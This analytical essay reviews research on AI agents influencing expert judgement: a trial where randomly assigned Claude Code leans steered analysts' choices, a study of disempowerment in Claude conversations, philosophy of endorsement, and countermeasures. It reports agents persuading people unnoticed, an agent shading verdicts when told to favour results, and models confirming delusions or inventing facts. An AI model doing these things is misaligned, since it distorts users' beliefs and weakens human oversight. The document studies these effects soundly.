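Some participants said which option they preferred before the agent gave its view. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. People sometimes change their minds without being contradicted, so subtracting the 6% leaves the switching that the disagreement caused. The paper puts this at 53 percentage points, close to the 54 that the rounded figures give.

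This comparison is also close to a randomised experiment. A coin flip decided the agent's lean regardless of which side the participant had taken, so the participants the agent contradicted should resemble those it agreed with.

The 60% figure rests on fewer decisions than the main result. Cornelißen reports that the agent stated its side first on 77% of decisions. If that rate holds for the four analytic choices, participants spoke first on about 46 of 200 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed with them on roughly 23. The 60% is therefore a rough estimate, but chance does not easily explain the gap between 60% and 6%.

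Participants sided with the agent somewhat less often when they gave their view before it did. When they spoke first, they ended up on the agent's side 94% of the time if it agreed with them and 60% of the time if it didn't, an average of 77%. For the overall rate to reach 86%, they must have followed the agent about 89% of the time when it spoke first. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether forming a view first protects people, because participants chose when to speak, and those who spoke early may have had firmer opinions.

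On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, as Cornelißen reports, that many probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. In those cases, the agent supplied a judgement rather than overruling an existing one.

A related series of experiments suggests that people readily fill such gaps with answers they are given. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, they became much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. The experiments measured overreliance, since the questions had right answers,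 but the analysts may have been similarly reluctant to leave a question open once they had seen an answer.

### A smaller effect on the recommendation

A separate coin flip determined whether the agent favoured rolling out the programme or discontinuing it. When the agent favoured rollout, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing.

With about 25 people in each group, a gap of 18 points amounts to four or five people. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of 45 points. The effect was probably smaller than the one on the analytic choices, but the trial had too few participants to estimate its size precisely.

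Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four questions, and their results provide stronger evidence for the analytic choices than for the recommendation.

| What the agent's lean might affect | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people choose on the four analytic choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether people give up a side they have taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy people recommend | +17 points | 0.069 |
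| Whether people recommend a policy that conflicts with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

According to TecnoAndroid, the test on recommendations also included another possible answer, prolonging the programme. The p-value was 0.037 in a simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusts for some participant characteristics. TecnoAndroid adds that both values are one-sided, meaning they come from a test for effects in the expected direction only. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to 0.07 and 0.14, so neither would fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

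The last row of the table concerns a more troubling possibility, that an agent could get experts to recommend something their own numbers don't support. The estimate of 23 points is large enough to worry about, but a trial with 50 people is too small to establish it. Researchers should test this again in a larger trial.

According to Mediafax, the researchers explain the weaker effect by noting that participants reached the recommendation with an estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold it was supposed to meet, which left less room for argument. But the estimate itself depended on the four analytic choices. In an unregistered exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the leans on those choices to correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

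This suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation mostly by affecting the choices, which changed the estimate from which the participant then drew a reasonable conclusion. Someone who checked only whether the recommendation matched the numbers would find nothing wrong. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, an instruction to select favourable results changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates, so an overseer may have to check both the choices behind an estimate and the conclusion drawn from it.

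The 82% may partly reflect chance. Four leans with two settings each make 16 combinations, which leaves about three participants per combination. Even if the leans had no effect, picking the more common recommendation in each group of three would "predict" about 76% of the recommendations used to make those picks, because small groups often agree by luck. The 61% baseline doesn't account for this kind of fitting. A simpler model, with one weight for each lean, is less able to fit chance agreement, and predicting the recommendations of new participants is a much harder test.

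Anthropic's post makes a bolder claim, quoted by Wright (2026) in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*: "we could largely predict what an analyst would recommend from the coin flips alone". The randomised effect on the choices makes the indirect route very plausible, but an exploratory result from one small sample is not yet enough to show that the coin flips can predict analysts' recommendations.

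### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants answered questions about what they had decided and why. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's.

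These figures don't establish that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, though press reports tended to treat them as proof of this. Cornelißen's headline says that experts follow the agent without realising it, and Wright writes that participants presented Claude's analysis as their own "apparently completely unconsciously".

An analyst who has been persuaded by an argument will naturally repeat it. A standard method also has a limited number of good arguments for it, so an analyst who chose difference-in-differences without help might give the same reasons as the agent. Estimating how much of the 77% is ordinary overlap would require knowing how often people give those reasons when no agent has suggested them. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain as ordinary overlap, and it is good evidence that at least some participants took their wording from the agent.

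The 15% figure is also ambiguous. People explaining a choice of method usually say why it suits the problem, not who suggested it, so a participant asked for reasons could be fully aware of the agent's role and still not mention it. Mediafax and TecnoAndroid describe the 15% as the share who acknowledged that their arguments came from the AI, but participants who did not mention the agent were not necessarily denying its influence.

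People in other settings do deny being influenced. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices anchored them as strongly as they anchored undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the professionals largely insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. The analysts may have been similarly mistaken about themselves, but to show this, researchers would have to ask them how much the AI agent had influenced each choice and compare their answers with the effect of the coin flips.

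The ownership rating is also easy to misread. It concerned the recommendation, where the agent's own lean had the weakest and least certain effect. Analysts who reached a conclusion by comparing the estimate with the threshold had some grounds for calling that conclusion their own, but they may have overlooked how much the estimate depended on earlier choices that the agent had steered. Only about half of the participants said the recommendation was mainly theirs.

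Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the rest, so an organisation couldn't have identified them by asking how sure they were. Wright reports that six participants worked out that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, though the trial doesn't show whether people fail to notice the influence or just fail to mention it. Either way, someone reading the analysts' written justifications could hardly have told that an agent had shaped them.

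### Strong leans, one task and a late registration

The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge deliberately strengthening the agent's preferences. An ordinary agent might present both options, or mention its choice without arguing for it. The trial therefore shows how much an agent that consistently argues for one side can sway experts in an hour, and the effect of everyday use could be much smaller.

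Even without an assigned lean, the agent wasn't neutral, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial assigned leans by coin flip, which pushed participants in different directions, so their errors of emphasis, if that is what they were, partly cancelled out across the group. A default lean would push everyone the same way. If experts would otherwise split evenly on a choice, and a default lean influenced them as strongly as the assigned leans did, 86% of them would choose the agent's option, and an outsider might take this for a professional consensus. Herdağdelen and colleagues give the same warning. However, the 91% figure shows only which options the agent tends to choose, not how hard it would argue for them with a person.

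The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and Cornelißen reports that just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or members of a cooperative's board might have been less willing to accept the agent's advice. This is plausible for the question of whether small farms should count as much as large ones, but less so for the choice between two statistical methods, where a farmer would probably have to rely on the agent even more than the analysts did. Nobody's livelihood depended on the result, so an analyst advising a real cooperative might have spent longer on each choice.

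The researchers registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, after 17 participants had begun the trial. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing questions or methods to fit the results, and registering late offers less protection.

The late registration can't account for the main finding. A follow rate of 86% among 50 people is equivalent to 43 people who always follow. Even if the first 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would need a follow rate of 79%, equivalent to 26 people who always follow. That still means a difference of about 58 points between leans. The late registration matters more for the recommendation, where a change in the analysis moves the p-value across 0.05. The researchers deserve credit for using the analysis with the less impressive result as their main one.

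The design depends on both options being defensible, but this limits the conclusion. No one can score the participants' choices as errors, and the experts had less reason to resist the agent because following it didn't make them less accurate. An analyst who accepts a reasonable suggestion on a close call might still reject a bad one, so the trial doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into a clear mistake 86% of the time.

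### The eleven who worked without an agent

Eleven of the 61 analysts did the task without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for the 50 who used Claude Code. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50.

The researchers warn that the groups aren't comparable. The 11 analysts who worked alone had chosen to, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would probably be slower and make more errors with or without an agent. If the groups were comparable, the results would be a strong argument for using the agent, since an analysis with a serious error is worse than one that leans towards a defensible option.

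The main result doesn't depend on this group, because it compares participants whose agents leaned one way with participants whose agents leaned the other. A randomised group without an agent would have shown what experts choose on their own. Without one, the trial can show that the agent influenced people's choices, but not how far it moved them from what they would otherwise have chosen. A randomised group with an ordinary, unprompted agent would have been just as useful, since most analysts will work with that kind of agent.

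### Persuaded, or just going along

Wright reports that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, called the study "one of the most important pieces of social science on human and AI interaction" that he had seen in some time. The study's main strength is that it measures influence on questions with no right answer, whereas most earlier studies could only count errors.

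TecnoAndroid objects to the more alarming interpretations. The agents gave sound arguments for reasonable options, and being convinced by an argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. People should change their minds when they hear good reasons, and a colleague who argued for difference-in-differences might have had a similar effect.

The paper partly anticipates this. Herdağdelen and colleagues write that participants let random leans settle most of the analysis "whether they were persuaded or went along", so their claim doesn't depend on the participants having been thoughtless. They are concerned that a preference nobody chose for good reasons decided the analysis. As Cornelißen reports, they also warn against taking reassurance from the weaker effect on the recommendation, given how well the earlier leans predicted the recommendation. The percentages don't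 show whether an influence like this is harmful when each argument is sound.

The objection identifies a gap in the design. The coin flips don't separate persuasion, deference and anchoring, because every agent with a lean also gave reasons, every participant knew that the view came from an AI, and the researchers didn't control who spoke first. The flips do separate the agent's influence from coincidence, and using a separate flip for each decision helps to distinguish influence on the analysis from direct influence on the recommendation.

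Several results still offer clues. The participants who changed sides are evidence against simple anchoring, because they had answered first and most gave up their answer when the agent disagreed. Persuasion would explain why so many repeated the agent's arguments, but people who had deferred might also borrow those arguments when later asked for a justification, because they already had them available. The 39% of decisions on which people neither took a side nor asked about alternatives look more like deference, although people can be convinced by an argument without saying so.

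Participants may also have followed the agent's advice because it was convenient. A coding agent writes the programs that carry out its advice, so a participant who agreed could let it continue, while one who disagreed had to stop it, explain what to do instead and perhaps check new code. Some participants may have accepted the agent's option because work on it was already under way, even though they found it no more convincing than the other. Researchers could test for this by having the agent prepare the code for both options before it argues for either.

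## When a decision counts as the person's own

An analyst who weighed both options and agreed with the agent would produce the same analysis as one who just let the agent carry on. Similarly, a reader can't tell from the bus manager's signed order whether the manager thought hard about the 50 mixed complaints or never knew they existed.

*Approval* is the outward act of accepting a reading, such as signing an order or clicking a button. *Endorsement* is accepting a reading as one's own after comparing it with live alternatives. An alternative is live if the person understands it and could really have chosen it. "Passengers are mainly afraid at the stop" is a live alternative for a manager who knows about the mixed complaints, but hardly for a manager who has seen only the figures 110 and 30.

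An organisation that takes approval as a sign of endorsement has to reckon with the following argument:

1. To endorse a reading, a person has to accept it against live alternatives.
2. People who see one reading often don't come up with others.
3. A signature doesn't show whether they did.

Approval is therefore weak evidence of endorsement. The manager's decision may still be a good one, and the manager who signed it is still accountable for it.

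### Whether owning a decision takes alternatives

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what makes a choice a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observed that people have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. One addict may take a drug while wishing that the craving had no power over him, while another takes it and is content to be someone who craves it. On Frankfurt's account, only the second addict acts on a desire that is his own, wherever that desire came from.

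By this test, the manager can own the decision to buy buses after reading a single summary, as long as the manager finds the case for punctuality convincing and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt came closer to requiring alternatives in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compares making up one's mind to checking a sum. A person may stop checking because the answer seems certain, or because another check isn't worth the effort. A commitment is decisive, he writes, when the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would require a change of mind. The manager may sincerely believe this about the buses and be mistaken, since looking at the mixed complaints might change the manager's mind.

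Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), adds a condition he calls procedural independence, which requires that the influences on people's views not undermine their ability to reflect, as hypnosis or manipulation would. A partial summary is a much milder influence than hypnosis. It leaves the manager's ability to reflect intact but provides less to reflect on.

Frankfurt's *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) discusses a case that counts against the requirement, Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. People often feel that commitments like this are the most their own, although they never treated the alternatives as real options. The requirement therefore needs loosening to include people like Luther, who wasn't tempted by the alternative but knew exactly what he was refusing and why. A manager who knows the case for lighting and dismisses it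 in ten seconds, for a reason, has endorsed the case for buses.

The requirement to consider alternatives also makes sense only for decisions with more than one reasonable answer. A person can accept that 110 + 30 = 140 without weighing other answers. But with the mixed complaints, most of the manager's job is to choose between defensible readings.

A person can also knowingly hand a decision to someone else. Dworkin argues that someone who chooses the discipline of a monastery or an army isn't less autonomous for that reason alone. By the same reasoning, a busy manager could choose to let the model sort the complaints and accept the result. But the person has to know roughly what they are handing over. The manager thought the job was reading and counting, when it also included deciding whether fear matters more than delay.

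### Why people stop at one reading

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people, who don't have time to investigate everything, use the feeling of clarity as a cue that they have thought enough. This usually works, because people who understand something tend to find it clear. But people will also stop inquiring when something produces the feeling without the understanding. Nguyen applies this to conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and to institutions that reduce complicated matters to simple scores.

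Nguyen is mostly concerned with how others can exploit this feeling of clarity, but a summary of complaints can produce it without anyone intending it. "110 mention late buses, and another 30 mention feeling unsafe" is short, easy to repeat at a meeting, and suggestive of a purchase. A manager who feels that the matter is clear has no obvious reason to keep looking into it.

This is a philosophical argument, and the experiments support only part of it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people were shown AI advice they hadn't asked for. It reports that the rate at which they withheld judgement, by saying "I don't know", fell from 35% to 1%. Paying people for accuracy made them withhold judgement more often and answer better, but those with AI still withheld it far less than those without. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude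 that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement and leaves their capacity intact.

The advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, and nobody has tested whether people stop as readily when it is usually right. Saying "I don't know" is different from thinking of another interpretation, though someone who is still unsure is at least open to one.

The trial of expert analysts is closer to the manager's situation. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. They did at least one of the two on the other 61%, so the trial supports saying that participants "often" did neither, but hardly anything stronger.

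Expertise seems to help some people hold off on accepting an AI's answer, though they may finish less of the task. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals with varying experience of data science thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's work. Invalid solutions are errors, though, and a person checking for errors may still not look for a second sound interpretation.

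None of this research measures how many interpretations people come up with when they work alone. A manager who has long worked on timetables might see only lateness, with or without a model. In that case the model wouldn't have narrowed the manager's view, but the manager's signature would still be poor evidence that they had considered anything else.

### What a signature tells an outsider

A signature can even make it less likely that the person considered an alternative. Suppose 100 managers receive the summary that favours lateness, and 30 of them look for another reading. Half of those 30 decide that safety matters more and refuse to sign the order for buses. Of the 70 who don't look further, 63 sign and seven refuse for unrelated reasons, such as the price. (All of these numbers are invented.)

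| | Sign | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Considered another reading | 15 | 15 |
| Did not | 63 | 7 |

Before anyone signs, there is a 30% chance that a given manager has considered another reading. That chance is 19% (15 out of 78) among those who sign and 68% among the 22 who refuse. The exact figures depend on the example, but whenever people who consider alternatives are less likely to sign than people who don't, knowing that someone signed lowers the chance that they considered one.

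Asking people whether a decision feels like their own may not help much in judging whether it is. About half of the analysts in the trial rated the recommendation as more theirs than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the agent had influenced these analysts' decisions about as much as those of the analysts who acknowledged its leading role.

Reading the whole record carefully may not reveal the alternatives either. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different descriptions, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents were more likely to reach an affirmative conclusion when the description concerned something they already believed was likely. Some also searched longer or chose different methods. As Yang points out, these prior beliefs appear in neither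 the task nor the record of the decision, so the person signing off on the decision could read every line without discovering why the agent chose one interpretation over another.

Active involvement is somewhat better evidence than a signature alone that a decision is the person's own, but it can also mislead. Gunsilius and colleagues note that when researchers ask an agent for revisions after seeing its results, they add their own selection to the agent's. A manager who twice sends the summary back for a stronger case for buses has been closely involved without ever considering the lamps.

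### People have always borrowed their frames

One objection is that the argument sets a standard no one has ever met. An analyst who uses difference-in-differences learned the method, and probably the reasons for it, from a teacher or a textbook. A manager who thinks about buses in terms of punctuality has spent years among colleagues who do the same. Dworkin himself accepts that people can't choose their principles from nothing, because upbringing and surroundings shape the person who chooses. If using someone else's frame made a decision no longer one's own, nobody would ever have made a decision of their own, and it would be strange to start worrying about this only when the frame comes from a language model.

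The objection is not decisive, because people can endorse a framing they didn't invent if they have alternatives to it, and they can borrow those alternatives too. A good textbook on causal inference sets out several methods and explains when each one fails. People also tend to know something about their advisers. A consultant from a bus manufacturer will probably recommend buses, which gives the manager a reason to ask someone else before signing. The model's summary contains no comparable hint. It also mixes interpretation with counting, so the manager may not notice which parts are interpretation.

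These are differences of degree, and some human advice is no better. A minister who gets a one-page brief with a single option is in much the same position as the bus manager, so a signature on such a brief has always been weak evidence that the minister endorses the decision.

### Honest reasons are supposed to move people

TecnoAndroid objects to alarm about the trial on the grounds that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. A stronger version of the objection is that a person who hears a good reason and isn't persuaded is merely stubborn. Requiring analysts to resist good arguments to prove that their judgement is their own would therefore reward bad judgement.

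That is true of each analyst individually, but a problem appears only when they are compared. There were good reasons for both options, and a coin flip determined which reasons each analyst heard. Analysts who heard different reasons then mostly reached different conclusions. Responding to reasons includes finding out whether there are any on the other side. A juror who hears only the prosecution may be right to find its evidence convincing, but no court asks for a verdict before the defence has had a chance to present its case.

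The objection holds for some of the analysts. People trained in causal inference already knew the main alternative to difference-in-differences, so it may have been a real option for them even if the agent never mentioned it. In Obozrevatel, 92% of participants followed the agent on what to measure, 90% on how to weight the farms, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to cover. These figures would fit if training made people slightly less likely to follow the agent on questions of method. But with 50 participants, gaps of ten points could easily be chance. Even at 82%, the agent's lean changed the share choosing a given method by 64 points.

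Some of the analysts who chose the agent's method had probably compared it with the alternative and preferred it. If so, they endorsed the method, and the agent's good arguments for it don't make the decision any less their own. The submitted analyses don't show which analysts made this comparison.

### What forty teams lose by following the same agent

The last and most practical objection is that when both options are defensible, a person loses nothing by following the model, since they end up with a defensible option and save time. Dworkin gives this some support in the chapter "Is More Choice Better than Less?", where he points out that choosing takes time and effort and makes people responsible for the result.

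That is roughly right for a single manager who really has no preference between the two readings, but a problem arises when many people follow the same model.

Suppose 40 research teams each choose independently between two defensible methods, with a 50% chance of choosing either. On average they will split 20 to 20, and about 19 times out of 20 the number choosing a given method will be between 14 and 26. Now suppose all 40 teams use an agent that favours the same method, and they follow it 86% of the time, the average rate in the trial. About 34 teams will then choose that method and six will choose the other.

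Of the 40 teams, 34 chose the same method because they were following a shared default, so their papers provide little more evidence about which method is better than a single run of the agent would. A reader who doesn't know this would reasonably conclude that the evidence favours that method. If the teams had worked independently and had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 120,000 times. The reader also loses useful information, since a 20–20 split would have shown that the question was open.

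The teams also lose something. If 50% of them would have chosen the favoured method anyway and 86% now do, then 36% have used a sound method that they would not have chosen by their own judgement.

The figure of 34 is close to a worst case. The researchers in the trial deliberately strengthened the agent's leans, and everyday agents may argue less hard. If teams followed the agent only 60% of the time, about 24 would agree. Agents may also vary in method from run to run, as Alizadeh and colleagues found. If the agent favoured one method in 70% of runs and the other in 30%, and the teams still followed it 86% of the time, the expected share would be

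0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.64,

or about 26 of the 40 teams, which could easily happen by chance. If the agent's leans were evenly divided, the teams would be back to 20. How much agents vary seems to depend on the task, because on the farm programme the agent without an assigned lean made the same choices in 91% of runs.

Most teams also don't use the same agent yet. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% used coding agents more than once a week. Of that group, 86% used Claude Code (unrelated to the trial's 86%), which is about 17% of the whole sample, or about seven teams out of 40.

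| How the 40 teams work | Teams expected to choose the favoured method |
|---|---|
| All independently | 20 |
| Seven with the same agent, the rest independently | 22 or 23 |
| All with an agent that leans the same way in 70% of runs | 26 |
| All with an agent that always leans the same way | 34 |

At the level of use in early 2026, a shared lean would have been almost impossible to notice among 40 papers. Actual use may have been even lower, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude. But use was much higher in some fields, reaching 39% among economists, and was more common among doctoral students than among tenured professors. If use keeps spreading, the other rows of the table will become more relevant.

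Bus operators would face a similar problem. If 40 of them gave similar complaints to the same model, and it always filed the mixed ones under lateness, most towns would get more buses and few would get lamps. Each manager could defend the decision, but passengers who are afraid at the stop would lose out almost everywhere, even though nobody had decided that their fear mattered less.

### Signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations

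The experiments so far gave people tasks that researchers had designed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for threats to people's own judgement in 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A model might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to conclude that jobs should come first, when they care most about nature. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment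 that they send without noticing that it misstates their position.

Sharma and colleagues count deference as a problem only if it leads to distorted beliefs, judgements or actions. They don't object to the loss of a skill in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's post about the study.

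| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

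Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In most of the worrying cases, people asked Claude what to do or what to write and usually accepted the answer with little resistance, without Claude pushing them towards anything. Some later regretted it, including people who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then felt that the words weren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement.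 They think these figures are probably minimums, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine people's own judgement got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had actually made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. These users chose to give ratings, so they may not be typical. Developers who train models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

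The classifier has limits that matter for the bus manager. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all those that people hadn't rated severe. The classifier also rates only the transcript, so it can miss that someone who accepted an answer without comment spent the evening arguing about it with a friend, or that someone who asked Claude several probing questions had already decided.

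The people in the study who gave up value judgements usually did so openly, by asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should care about. The bus manager, by contrast, asks a business question and gets accurate numbers. Nothing in the conversation mentions a choice between fear and delay, so a classifier would probably rate it "none" if the screening step didn't remove it first. To detect the missing alternative, the classifier would need to go through the 200 complaints and file the 50 mixed ones the other way.

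## Procedures that protect independent judgement

A bus operator can't easily tell from a conversation or a signature whether a manager considered another reading, but it can change how its managers use the model. Researchers have proposed and tested several procedures, and those below change what people see, when they see it, or what they have to do before they accept the model's answer. Warnings are less promising. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories.

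| Procedure | What the bus manager would do | What it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | Write down a view before opening the summary | Anchoring and deference |
| Ask for several readings | Read the best case for lateness and the best case for safety | One-sided persuasion |
| Ask for evidence, not a recommendation | Propose lateness and read what counts for and against it | Deference |
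| Pause or reflect | Answer a question about the summary before signing | Deference |
| Balance the prompt or add a second model | Ask about both problems, or have another model sort the complaints afresh | The model's own lean |

The right-hand column is partly guesswork, because the trials rarely separated the effects of anchoring, persuasion and deference. Most of the trials also used questions with a correct answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that most earlier research on overreliance did too.

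### Writing down a view before seeing the model's

If a manager writes down a view before seeing the model's, the manager's view becomes the starting point, and any disagreement between the two is easy to see. A team at Duke University gave similar advice after testing a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms. According to an essay in Time, the team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and then use the tool as a second opinion.

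Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which physicians consulted a model either before or after giving their own answers. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then pasted their answers into the model and could revise them after reading its assessment. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

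| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the model (the first answers of those who answered first) | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the model's output first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The trial therefore provides no evidence that forming a view first improves answers, and some evidence that it makes them worse.

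The comparison is imperfect because Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five people, which left 27 physicians in one group and 43 in the other. Six of the physicians who were supposed to answer first also didn't always follow the instructions. Some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case a second time, which could have helped even without a model. The 2026 journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describes the trial as exploratory.

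They also found, unexpectedly, that the model can anchor on the person's answers. They had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had received them, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion like this is less useful than it seems. The bus manager should therefore write their first view on paper or in a separate file, not in the conversation.

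Once people have committed to a judgement, they may also ignore the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants looked for signs of disease in X-rays of animals. Those who saw the AI's findings together with the image were more likely to anchor on them, though barely so for findings critical to the animal's life. Those who had to make a provisional diagnosis first rarely changed it when the AI disagreed, and they rated the AI less useful.

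### Protecting the first judgement or improving the last

The X-ray readers mostly kept their first answers, but in the 2026 trial of expert analysts, people who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. One possible reason is that the X-ray tool only reported whether it had found something and how confident it was, while the agent argued its case and could also write the code. Another is that the X-ray readers had to commit to a diagnosis, while the analysts had only mentioned a preference in conversation, perhaps tentatively. Neither study tested these explanations.

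Writing down a judgement doesn't guarantee that people will keep it, and it isn't obvious that they should. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%. If they had not been allowed to revise their answers, their average score would have stayed at 75%.

Protecting a first judgement and improving the final one are therefore different aims. If a question has a right answer, the final judgement is usually what matters, and a procedure is harmful if it makes people stick to a wrong diagnosis. The bus manager's question has no right answer, so a switch from safety to lateness is neither a correction nor a mistake.

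A written first view still helps the manager keep an alternative in mind. A manager who wrote "people are frightened at the stop" and then reads a summary with figures of 110 and 30 has a reason to ask how the summary accounts for the frightened passengers.

Recording people's views before they read a summary also helps the operator. Suppose ten managers write down their views, and five favour buses and five favour lamps. They all read the same summary, and then nine choose buses. The final vote looks almost unanimous, but the first views show that the question was open and that at least four managers changed their minds after reading the summary. The operator could then examine it more closely, even if the managers who switched were sincerely convinced.

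The drawback is that the manager has to do some of the work that the model was supposed to save. But the manager can form a rough first view without reading all 200 complaints. A random sample of 30 would contain seven or eight of the 50 mixed complaints on average, probably enough for the manager to notice that lateness and fear often occur together.

### Several readings, each with its best case

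A manager worried about one-sided persuasion can ask the model for two or three interpretations and the strongest argument for each. The arguments probably matter, because in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a bare list of options drew physicians to poor treatments as well as good ones.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested AI help that presents arguments instead of a single suggestion. Their 450 participants looked through a simulated social media feed, reported illegal posts and chose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One group had no AI help. Another saw one suggested provision with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Each participant with AI help reported two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI right about one and wrong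 about the other.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 points when the AI was wrong is large. The loss of 4.7 points when it was right could be chance, but if it is real, the better format depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If it is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the two formats do equally well when

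28 × *e* = 4.7 × (1 − *e*),

which gives *e* ≈ 0.14. By this rough calculation, showing several provisions leads to more correct reports overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

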